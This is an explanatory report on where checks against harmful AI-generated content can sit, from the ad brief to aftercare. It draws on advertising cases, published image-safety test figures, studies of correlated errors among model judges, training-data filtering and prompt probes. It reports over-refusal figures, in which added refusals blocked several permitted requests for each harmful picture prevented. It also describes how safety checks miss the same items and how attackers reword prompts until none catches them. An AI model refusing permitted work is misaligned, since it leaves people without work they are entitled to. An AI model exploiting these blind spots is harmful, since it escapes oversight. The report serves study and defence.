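# Late-stage review and process-embedded checks for harmful AI-generated content

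## Where a check can sit in the making of generated content

A harmful output is AI-generated text, images or video that is illegal, breaks the producer's stated policy, or injures someone by being false, abusive or dangerous. AI companies, platforms and publishers try to stop harmful outputs at different stages. A late-stage review is a decision by a person or a machine to release or block a finished item before its audience sees it. A process-embedded check happens earlier in production, such as at the brief, the prompt, the generation itself or an edit. Post-publication review means finding and removing harmful content after its audience can see it. A harmful output that passes every check and reaches its audience is called an escape.

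OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, which it promotes for uses including product shots and brand mascots. Advertising is a useful example of how checks work because an advertisement passes through nearly every step of production, and regulators publish their findings when one goes wrong.

### One advertisement from brief to aftercare

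In an invented example, a shop sells a car seat suitable only for children over fifteen months and wants an online advertisement with an AI-generated picture and caption. The resulting advertisement shows a newborn in the seat above the words "Safe from the very first ride". Nobody involved meant any harm, but a parent who believes the advertisement may strap a newborn into a seat that will not protect the child.

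A check can sit at the brief, before there is a picture or final wording to review. The marketing manager names the toddler's seat, the audience ("new parents") and the selling points, but forgets the age limit. A checker can compare each claim with the evidence for it and ask why a toddler's seat is being aimed at new parents. Television has long had a check at this stage. Clearcast, the body that clears British television commercials, asks for the script and the evidence behind its claims before filming and answers within about three working days, according to its *Clearance Process*.

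**The prompt.** A designer turns the brief into an instruction such as "a smiling baby in this car seat, soft morning light." A checker can read the request and judge its intent, but can't see what the model will draw, and "baby" covers a range of ages. No content policy forbids the request. The prompt also lacks anything the brief left out. *Design Your Ad* (2026) describes a single model that generates an advertisement's picture and text together, from prompts with slots for a product description and its selling points. Some of those prompts tell the model to use only words from the selling points. This guards against invented claims, but it can't add an age limit that was never written down.

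**Generation.** Once the picture exists, a check can find faults that could not be found by reading the prompt. *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses more than a million generated product images from the Chinese retailer JD.com, labelled by human annotators. In the bad images, the product floated in the air, was the wrong size for its surroundings (a massage chair smaller than a cabinet), blended into the background, or had legs or a pedestal that the real product lacks. The car seat picture shows a newborn in a seat. A checker who doesn't have the age limit would find nothing to object to, and the caption has not been written yet.

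**Editing and assembly.** The designer crops the picture and sets the caption over it. The caption would be harmless over a picture of a two-year-old, and the picture makes no claim about safety, but together they are false and dangerous. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in Britain, dealt with this pattern in a 2026 case about the chatbot app SoulTalk. The advertisement used five AI-generated images of women, cropped so that no sexual act was in view. The regulator found that the poses, framing and repetition still implied one, and that the "accept" and "decline" buttons underneath presented the women as content to select. The same year, the ASA ruled against an advertisement for the AI video app PixVideo that showed a woman before and after an edit that bared her skin. The words and a heart-eyes emoji strengthened the impression that the app could undress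 people. PixVideo's maker replied that its software blocked explicit imagery, but conceded a failure of oversight in the advertisement. The safeguards covered what users made with the app, while the advertisement implied that the app allowed such imagery.

**Approval.** The approver sees the whole item, with its picture, caption and layout, for the first time, but doesn't see the prompt, the discarded versions or the safety certificate unless someone has attached them. The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026), a voluntary British code, bases the level of review on the possible harm to consumers. Automated screening and spot checks can be enough for low-risk material. One expert reviews medium-risk material, and claims about health, safety or a product's efficacy need several stages of expert review and senior approval.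 The car seat caption belongs in the top tier, but it will be reviewed at that level only if someone recognises it as a safety claim.

**Publication.** Approving the parts of an advertisement does not settle what the audience will see. In 2023 the ASA upheld a complaint about a pyjama advertisement placed on a gaming site by Google's Performance Max, which automatically combines an advertiser's texts and images. The regulator did so partly because the photograph of a model in an unbuttoned top appeared there alone and so dominated the advertisement. In a case about the online clinic Phlo, the ASA objected to the software-written words "Weight loss Injections", because advertisers may not promote prescription-only medicines to the public. Phlo said the line drew on the user's search term, while Google said such headlines come from the advertiser's own website.

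The approval step can be missing altogether. *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen*, a case note by the law firm RPC, describes an e-cigarette advertisement that a third-party site generated from an eBay listing. The seller said it had not known about the advertisement, but the regulator still held it responsible. The law firm Lewis Silkin likewise concludes from the pyjama ruling and later ones that automation does not reduce an advertiser's responsibility.

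**Aftercare.** Once the car seat advertisement is public, a checker can see it in context and read complaints from people who know about car seats, but some parents will already have seen it. In Britain, the advertising regulator (ASA) handles complaints and also searches for breaches itself. The *Annual Report 2025*, from ASA and the committee that writes the advertising code (CAP), records more than 40,000 resolved complaints. ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* describes AI models that processed about 60 million online advertisements in 2025 and flagged possible breaches for human experts to decide. The Phlo case began with that system.

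### When a check happens, and who makes it

Whether a check comes early or at the end is a separate choice from whether software or a person does it, and all four combinations are in daily use.

A person or a machine can check content before it is made or after it is finished. At RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, a committee reads scripts, and production can begin only after its written approval, under the *RTE Commercial Clearance Process* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that tests each request against policy before the image model receives it. At Clearcast, a member of staff watches the finished commercial for compliance before it goes to broadcasters. Google's software also screens finished advertisements before they run, and it uses information beyond the advertisement itself. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever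 see them* lists the age of the account and patterns across a campaign among the signals.

Many procedures combine automated and human judgment at a single step. Clearcast's final stage starts with automatic tests of sound and of flashing that could trigger epileptic seizures, and a person looks only at what passes. *From Prompt to Production*, a paper on advertising images, describes a fully automated workflow but still treats human oversight as essential.

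Whether a check counts as early or late also depends on what the user is making. OpenAI runs a further check on each finished picture before showing it to the user. This is a late-stage review for someone who only wanted a picture, but for the shop with the car seat, the same check is embedded in the making of the advertisement. It runs before the caption exists, so it cannot catch harm that comes from combining the picture with the caption.

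### Shingo's three inspections

Manufacturers faced the choice between checking the product and checking the process long before generative AI. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer associated with Toyota, distinguished three kinds of inspection in his 1986 book *Zero Quality Control*. Grout and Downs explain them with factory examples in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*.

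Judgment inspection sorts defective goods from acceptable ones at the end. Customers get fewer bad items, but the process keeps producing them at the same rate, and Shingo cautioned against relying on this kind of inspection. Informative inspection uses what the inspector finds to correct the process. It works best when the feedback is fast, so Shingo had workers check the work of the previous station or, better still, their own. In one of his methods, a worker who must fit two springs under two buttons first counts two springs into a small dish. If a spring is left in the dish at the end, the worker can immediately see that one is missing from the product.

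Source inspection checks for the conditions that would cause a defect before the defect occurs. At General Motors, a machine welded nuts to a metal panel where the operator couldn't see them, and it sometimes ran with no nut in place. Engineers put a wire through the electrode so that current flowed only when a nut was there, and the machine didn't run without that current. RTÉ's rule that production must wait for written approval works the same way. For the car seat, source inspection would be a brief that nobody can submit until the age limit is filled in.

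*Informative Inspection and Daily Work* reproduces a diagram of Shingo's in which the two better methods form a short and a long route. On the short route, someone corrects the error before it becomes a defect. On the long route, the defect occurs, and studying it leads to a change in the process. A late-stage review belongs to the long route if its findings are used to change the process, and otherwise it is only sorting. For example, the review is sorting if the approver rejects the car seat advertisement and the designer just makes another picture, but it improves the process if the rejection leads the shop to add an age field to every brief.

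In the JD.com project, Du and colleagues trained an inspector model on the human labels to judge whether a picture was fit for use. At first, they had the generator make pictures until one passed, which worked but took many attempts. They then used the inspector to train the generator, a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise, here over 40 steps. The inspector scored the picture as it stood at one of the last ten steps, and they adjusted the generator to make a pass more likely.

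When the inspector's verdict was the only target, 99.8% of pictures passed, but their backgrounds became plain and repetitive, which safely avoided all the listed faults. The team had to add a penalty that kept the prompt's influence on the picture close to what it had been in the original model. So feedback from a final check improves a process only as far as the check measures what people want from the process.

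From Shingo's point of view, feedback can also go to the wrong part of the process. Meta uses each decision by its human reviewers to train its detection technology, which improves later inspections but doesn't change what people post. The factory analogy is also weaker here. Grout and Downs recommend mistake-proofing for oversights and omissions, such as the missing age limit, but a fraudster writes a deceptive advertisement on purpose, so a better form would not prevent it.

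### Recall, false alarms and rare harms

Three numbers describe how a check performs. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly stops. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, which depends on the material and not on the check.

Suppose that 100 of one million items are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A check with 95% recall catches 95 of them and lets 5 through. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also stops 1% of the 999,900 harmless items, which is 9,999. It has raised 10,094 flags, and 95 of them are right. That is 0.94%. The share of flags that are right is the check's precision, and for a base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f it is

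precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Catching all 100 harmful items would raise precision to only 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of 100 would raise precision to about 49%, as would a base rate 100 times higher with the same check. The JD.com inspector reached 86% precision with 85% recall, but it checked the output of a generator that often made errors.

Base rates in published advertising can be very low. ASA's *Environmental claims in travel agent ads* (2025) reports on 362,000 travel advertisements, of which 213, or about 0.06%, probably broke the rules on environmental claims. The check from the worked case would raise some 3,800 flags on those advertisements, and about 200 would be correct. ASA's *Clearing the air* found only five failures among 140,000 advertisements by air travel companies, though it counted only breaches of principles from a few earlier rulings.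 Both figures cover one kind of breach in one trade, so they are a poor guide to harm in general, and a fraud team would see quite different numbers.

Only 319 of the 362,000 travel advertisements made any environmental claim, and the 213 probable breaches were among them. A first check that removed advertisements without such a claim would leave few enough for an expert to read, and about two-thirds of those would be probable breaches. However, the expert would never see a claim that the first check missed.

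Published performance figures seldom include all three numbers. Google's *Ads Safety Report* for 2025 says that the company blocked over 99% of policy-violating advertisements before they ran. This is a recall figure, but its denominator can include only the violations Google learned about. The Phlo advertisement violated Google's policies, and Google removed it after learning of the regulator's investigation. The report says that wrongful suspensions of advertisers fell by 80%, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate.

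OpenAI tested its image safeguards with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a harmful picture that a user would have seen. The company warns that such prompts are not typical of ordinary use, so none of these percentages is a base rate. The test also cannot give a false positive rate for ordinary prompts, because it used only hostile ones. That rate matters because, at 4 billion images a week, a rate of 1% would mean roughly 40 million harmless pictures blocked.

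## How several checks combine, and where one pays for itself

A harmful item that has to pass two checks escapes only if both miss it. Suppose that the checks have recalls r1 and r2, and that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. Both checks then miss a share (1 − r1)(1 − r2) of the harmful items, so

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2).

Two checks with recalls of 80% and 70% would miss 20% and 30% of harmful content on their own, but only 6% together if their misses are independent. A third independent check with 70% recall would bring that down to 1.8%.

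False stops accumulate too. If each of two checks wrongly stops 1% of harmless items, and either one can block, the pair stops almost 2%. Blocking only the items that both checks flag would cut false stops to 0.01%, but recall would fall to 56%.

### Why checks miss the same items

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but they usually aren't, because some harmful items are hard for any check to detect. Suppose half the harmful items are obvious and half are subtle, and each of two checks catches 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones. Each check then has a recall of 70%, so the formula predicts that 9% of harmful items will get past both. The actual share is 15.25%, the average of 0.25% for the obvious items and 30.25% for the subtle ones.

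In general, the share of items that both checks miss is (1 − r1)(1 − r2) plus the covariance of their misses, which is positive when the checks tend to miss the same items. At worst, the weaker check catches nothing that the stronger one misses, and the pair is no better than the stronger check alone. The covariance is negative when each check tends to catch what the other misses.

Several checks can miss the same harmful content because they lack the same information. A check on the prompt and a check on the picture would both pass a picture of a newborn in a toddler's car seat, because neither has the seat's age limit. Attackers also cause shared misses, since someone who keeps rewording a request until it gets through is searching for content that every check misses.

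### Two layers in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports the overlap between two checks, so we can use it to test the formula. The prompt-layer check screens the request, and the output-layer check, which OpenAI calls the image layer, screens the finished picture. OpenAI generated pictures from hostile prompts and used a grading model to identify those that violated its policies. It then counted how many of these each layer would have caught, whether or not the other layer also caught them. The test covered an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools such as web search before it generates the picture.

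| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt layer catches | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image layer catches | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| At least one layer catches | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both layers miss | 27 | 58 |
| Both would miss if independent | about 20 | about 56 |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

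In instant mode, the image layer missed 87 of 685 violating pictures and the prompt layer missed 156. If the checks were independent, both would have missed about 20 of the same pictures (87 × 156 / 685), but they both missed 27. The prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures that the image layer caught, but 69% of those that the image layer missed. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. In thinking mode, the number of pictures missed by both layers was almost exactly what would be expected if the checks were independent.

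The layers were probably this close to independent because they examine different things. Some content is explicit in the picture but only implied in the text, and sometimes the purpose is clear only from the text.

A layer adds much less than its recall suggests. In instant mode, the prompt layer alone would have caught 77.2% of the 685 violating pictures, but only 60 (8.8% of the 685) that the image layer would have missed. The image layer caught 129 that the prompt layer missed.

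### A safer generator leaves harder cases

Thinking mode produced violating pictures at a rate 3.3 times lower than instant mode. OpenAI attributes this to "safe completions", training that teaches the model to turn a hostile request into a harmless picture. But the checks missed 12.5% of the violating pictures in thinking mode, 3.2 times the 3.9% they missed in instant mode. These two changes nearly cancelled out, so almost the same share of all pictures were violating and got past both layers. If the checks had missed only 3.9% in thinking mode too, about 18 violating pictures would have escaped instead of 58.

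OpenAI gives no reason for the lower recall. The likely reason is that the model's training mostly removes the easier cases, such as openly hostile requests, which the checks would have caught anyway. This is an inference, but the counts fit it. Scaled down to 3,112 generations, thinking mode produced about 208 violating pictures. The number that the prompt layer would have caught fell from 529 to about 99, or 81%. The number it would have missed fell by only 30%, and the number that both layers missed barely changed, from 27 to 26.

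There are other possible explanations. Thinking mode may produce pictures that are harder to judge. The two samples also differ, because thinking mode produced so few violating pictures at first that the company ran the prompts again. This gave 6,944 pictures from 3,112 prompts, so some prompts must have contributed more pictures than others.

A measured recall applies only to the kind of content it was measured on. If a team upgraded its generator from instant to thinking mode but still assumed 96.1% recall, its checks would miss three times as much harmful content as it expected. The team would need to retest its checks after every change to an earlier step.

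The safer generator is still worth having because it depends less on the checks. If the image layer failed, the prompt layer alone would let violating images through in 5.0% of instant-mode generations and 3.5% of thinking-mode ones. If both layers failed, the rates would be 22.0% and 6.7%.

### Results by type of harm

OpenAI's September 2026 card for Images 2.5 reports results from a similar test by policy area. The table shows those for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, with the earlier Images 2.0 in the last column.

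| Policy area | Harmless picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
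| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

Hostile prompts for sexual pictures rarely ended in a harmless picture, but the safeguards stopped nearly all the rest. Prompts about wrongdoing ended in a harmless picture 86.9% of the time, yet this area had the highest share of violating pictures shown. This may be because a check can often recognise nudity from the picture alone, whereas whether a picture helps someone commit a crime may depend on what its text means or how that person will use it. Whatever the cause, the area with the most blocks is not necessarily the one that most needs another check.

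The "blocked" column combines blocks by the prompt layer with blocks by the image layer, so these figures can't show how much the two overlap. The column also doesn't separate blocks that prevented a violating picture from blocks of requests the model would have answered harmlessly. Dividing the blocked share by everything that wasn't harmless therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of recall.

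The samples are also small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, where one picture is 2.56%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the 2.5 models and Images 2.0 in how often violating pictures reached the user. Images 2.0 let through 1.64% overall in this test, about twice its rate in April, so the results of the two tests are not comparable. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that model, so the September figures describe the previous release.

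We can learn little from hostile prompts about people who cause harm by accident, like the shop with the car seat. Both tests also used a model as the grader. In April, the grader judged each picture ten times and the company used the consensus. This reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Even a few overlooked pictures could change the result considerably. If the grader overlooked 5% of the violating pictures in instant mode, and both layers missed the same ones, there would be about 721 violating pictures instead of 685, the misses would rise from 27 to 63, and combined recall would fall from 96.1% to 91.3%.

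Recognising some harms takes an expert. For Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess whether pictures, such as infographics, could help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough that they might. A grader without that knowledge could not have told which pictures were accurate.

### When one model checks another

The grader, the checks and the generator are all AI models, so it matters how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against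 13% for random picking.

This matters for a checker that works out its own answer and compares. Such a checker misses an error only when it makes the same mistake, because it objects to any answer that differs from its own. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, and some gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. The judges also underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

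Using another company's model only partly solves the problem of shared errors. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

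Raw agreement can mislead, because two good models agree often simply by being right. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. For decisions with two possible outcomes, their measure is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

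where the expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A value of 0 means that errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they overlap completely. Applied to the violating pictures in the Images 2.0 test, with a catch counted as a right answer, k is about 0.07 in instant mode and 0.02 in thinking mode.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of other models without an answer key. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a large model in Meta's Llama family. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a comparison of 130 models that paired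 only models from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Both studies are limited as evidence about harmful content because they mostly used multiple-choice questions and their models date from early 2025 or before. Goel and colleagues also found only a correlation between similarity and generous marking. They note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

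The findings probably carry over best to content that is harmful because it is false. If a model gives the wrong dose of a medicine because of an error in its training data, a checker trained on similar data may well accept it. Giving the checker something the first model lacked, such as the official dosing leaflet, should help more than switching to another model of the same kind. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pairing of judge and model against known answers. For safety checks, that means having people label a sample of what the checker passed as well as what it stopped.

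The same problem affects safeguards that seem different. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse, but later work found that the two work similarly. Combining such safeguards adds less protection than their separate results suggest.

### When a check is worth its cost

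An extra check pays for itself when

harmful items stopped × loss avoided by stopping each one here > cost of checking + cost of false stops.

The loss avoided depends on what would have happened next. If a later check would have caught the item, stopping it now saves only the work in between. If the item would have escaped, stopping it prevents the harm itself. For an average item, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, the condition is

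b × r × L > c + (1 − b) × f × s,

where L is the average loss avoided, c is the cost of one check and s is the cost of one false stop.

An image service that already has an output-layer check is considering adding a prompt-layer check. The vendor Moda lists a price of about $0.041 for a picture from GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, and the other prices in this example are invented. The example assumes that 1,000 of a million requests would lead to a violating picture, and that both layers perform as they did in the instant-mode test. The prompt-layer check would catch 772 of the 1,000, including 88 that the output layer would miss. If a violating picture that gets through costs $50 on average, stopping those 88 would save $4,400, and not generating the 772 pictures would save another $32.

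Running the check costs a tenth of a cent per request, or $1,000 for a million requests. If it wrongly stops 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless requests, and each false stop costs 50 cents in lost business, that adds about $2,500. The service would gain $4,432 for about $3,500, so the check is worth having, but only by about $900. At a false positive rate above about 0.7%, the check would lose money.

Someone who credited the new check with all 772 catches at $50 each would put its value at $38,600, about eleven times its cost. The return also depends on the generator. If the service switched to a model that cut violating pictures by the same proportion as thinking mode did, the new check would stop only about 32 escapes, worth $1,600, which is less than the check costs.

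The $50 is the hardest figure to defend. A crude joke and false medical advice have no meaningful average cost, so a service would do better to repeat the calculation for each type of harm. The cost of a false stop varies too. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, a developer describes asking for six pictures and receiving only an error message, which listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". This suggests that a single false stop can block more than one picture, though one complaint doesn't establish how often that happens.

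### Before a costly, irreversible or concealing step

A common rule in operations management is to inspect just before a step that is costly, can't be undone or will hide faults. This rule follows from the cost condition. Inspecting before a costly step avoids wasting that step on something defective. Inspecting before an irreversible step prevents a permanent loss, and inspecting before a step that hides faults catches those that later checks would be more likely to miss.

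Clearcast asks for a commercial's script before filming because filming is expensive. Publication can't be fully undone, because the producer can delete an advertisement but can't make people forget it. Steps that hide information are easier to overlook. After a designer crops a picture, the approver can't see what was outside the frame. After a model condenses ten documents into one paragraph without references, an editor can't easily tell which sentence has no source.

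Generating a single picture takes little time or money. In Moda's examples it took 23 to 31 seconds, and in the worked example the saving on pictures was $32 out of $4,432. A prompt-layer check on such a service is therefore worth running only if it catches enough that the output layer would miss. If the next step were a day of filming, avoiding wasted work could be reason enough to run the check.

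In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that faults left until a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort to resolve. They found no evidence that late fixes were "very much" harder, which they defined as taking more effort than the fixes in all the earlier phases combined. These results count against the claim, often made by advocates of early checks, that a fault always takes far more effort to fix the later someone finds it.

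Menzies and colleagues also traced nearly every citation for the claim to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works. The book's data came from large systems of the 1970s. Other evidence was mixed, and the raw data were often no longer available. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that on large projects, faults cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

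The 171 projects are not a random sample, because all of them used the Team Software Process, a development method from the organisation where two of the researchers worked. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mainly records what a team does and could not have removed such a large effect. Teams that keep such careful records may still be better than most at finding and fixing faults. The study is strong evidence that late fixes are not always harder, but they could still be much harder on some projects.

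One explanation Menzies and colleagues offer is that modern tools make it quick to change existing code. Image generation has made pictures quick to replace too, so fixing them late can also take little effort. However, the study measured the effort of repairing a fault, not the damage it did to users. Correcting the car seat caption takes about a minute whether the shop does it the day before publication or the day after, but by the day after, a parent may already have put a newborn in the seat.

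## Checks before and during generation

An AI company can start preventing harmful outputs long before anyone types a request, by choosing what its model learns from and training it to refuse harmful requests. It can also screen each prompt and stop a text or image partway through generation. Earlier checks are based on less of the final output.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a language model from learning about a dangerous subject by removing text about it from the training data. OpenAI runs safety classifiers on its image models' training data to reduce explicit and other harmful material.

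In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. Their filter first searched every document for words on a blocklist and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This step took little computing power and cleared about 92% of the documents. A small classifier could then check the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged.

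The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered data showed little knowledge of the removed biology and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. Filtering helps most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A few hundred steps of retraining usually undo safeguards added after the original training. The models trained on filtered data resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant biology.

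However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if they received it, for example through a search tool. A company that connects such a model to the web therefore needs other checks as well.

Filtering whole documents also discards useful text, because a page about something else may be removed for a few sentences on the dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

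A language model learns by predicting each next token and adjusting itself to reduce its error. In one version of their experiment, Rathi and Radford skipped this adjustment for medical tokens but let the model read them as context. In another, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents.

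Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. When medical tokens were replaced in the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

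Studies differ on whether filtering makes it harder to teach a model to respond properly, as it might if a model needs to know a subject to recognise the questions it should refuse. Earlier studies of toxic language found that models trained on less of it were harder to teach how to respond to it. But Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

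Both studies used stand-ins and fairly small models, so they are only indirect evidence about the largest systems. They also dealt with harms that depend on specialised knowledge, which filtering suits best. A model needs no special knowledge to write an insult or to put a newborn in the wrong car seat. Filtering has a mixed record with images. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion 2.x could still generate sexually explicit images although its makers had filtered out the most explicit training examples.

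### Refusals and their price

After a model's initial training, developers train it further on how to respond, including when to refuse. Refusals stop some harmful outputs but also block some acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives figures on both effects for the image generator that it added to ChatGPT in March 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

In that system, the chat model could decline to start the image tool. If it went ahead, classifiers could still block the prompt, and a further check could block the finished picture. OpenAI tested the system with the blocks alone and then with chat refusals added. Two scores measured how often the system avoided producing pictures that broke policy and how often it avoided refusing requests that policy allowed.

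| Source of test prompts | Safe output: blocks only | Safe output: with refusals | No over-refusal: blocks only | No over-refusal: with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human red teamers' prompts, refusals cut safety failures from 45 to 29 per thousand but raised over-refusals from 59 to 144. If both rates are shares of the same set of conversations, refusing prevented 16 violating pictures per thousand conversations but wrongly blocked 85 more requests, or about five for each picture prevented. Adding refusals is then worthwhile only if a violating picture does more than about five times as much damage as a wrongful refusal.

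On the real-world scenarios, the increase in over-refusals almost disappeared, at only three more per thousand. The benefit also shrank, to three fewer violating pictures per thousand. Red teamers write many prompts close to the line between allowed and forbidden, where a model is most likely to make mistakes in both directions. A company that looked only at red-team results would overestimate how much refusals annoy its ordinary users and how much refusals protect them.

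OpenAI chose the real-world prompts from across its safety categories to represent production traffic. Without chat refusals, about 7% of them led to a violating image, a higher failure rate than on the red-team prompts. OpenAI does not explain why the rate was higher, and 7% seems implausible as the rate for all user requests.

Developers can also train a model to answer safely instead of refusing outright, as OpenAI did with the thinking mode of Images 2.0. A user whose request is less harmful than it sounds still gets a picture, although it may not be the one they wanted. A score that counts only refusals would not measure this drawback.

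### Screening the prompt

A prompt-layer check is separate from the model that answers, so a company can change the check's rules without retraining the model. In systems that edit pictures, the check also has to examine what the user uploads. For Images 2.5, OpenAI analyses the uploaded picture and the instruction together, because an instruction that is harmless for one photograph can be harmful for another.

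OpenAI's 2025 image generator included a simpler check of this kind. Users were not allowed to edit realistic photographs of children, so a classifier estimated whether an uploaded photograph showed a child or an adult. OpenAI set it to treat doubtful cases as children, accepting that some young-looking adults would be unable to edit their own photographs. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as realistic pictures of children were not.

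Having a second language model read every prompt can double the cost of a service if the checker is as capable as the model it protects. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper method that Google now uses in its Gemini models. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read. The method uses a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Since the model computes them anyway, the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a checker.

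The probes in the study look for requests to help with cyberattacks. In the simplest kind, each token gets a score and the probe averages them:

score = (1/n) × (w·x1 + w·x2 + … + w·xn),

where n is the number of tokens, each x is the list of activations for one token, and w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. The average works poorly for long inputs, because a few suspicious tokens barely change it. This probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long inputs. Taking the highest score of any single token solves that problem but creates another, since a long harmless input has many chances to contain one high score. The researchers' preferred design averages over short windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window. It missed 3% of the harmful requests in long inputs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless ones.

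The preferred probe still missed 8.6% of short attack requests, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model also tested as a checker. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. When choosing the threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

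The probe classifies prompts with clearly high or low scores and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the check. The study covers only what users send to the model and leaves probes of the model's answers for later work.

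### Stopping a text while the model writes it

A language model writes one token at a time, and chat services usually show the text as the model produces it. A service whose checker needs the complete answer must either make the user wait or show text that it may have to withdraw. A streaming check avoids this choice by examining the text as the model produces it and cutting off the answer when it detects harm.

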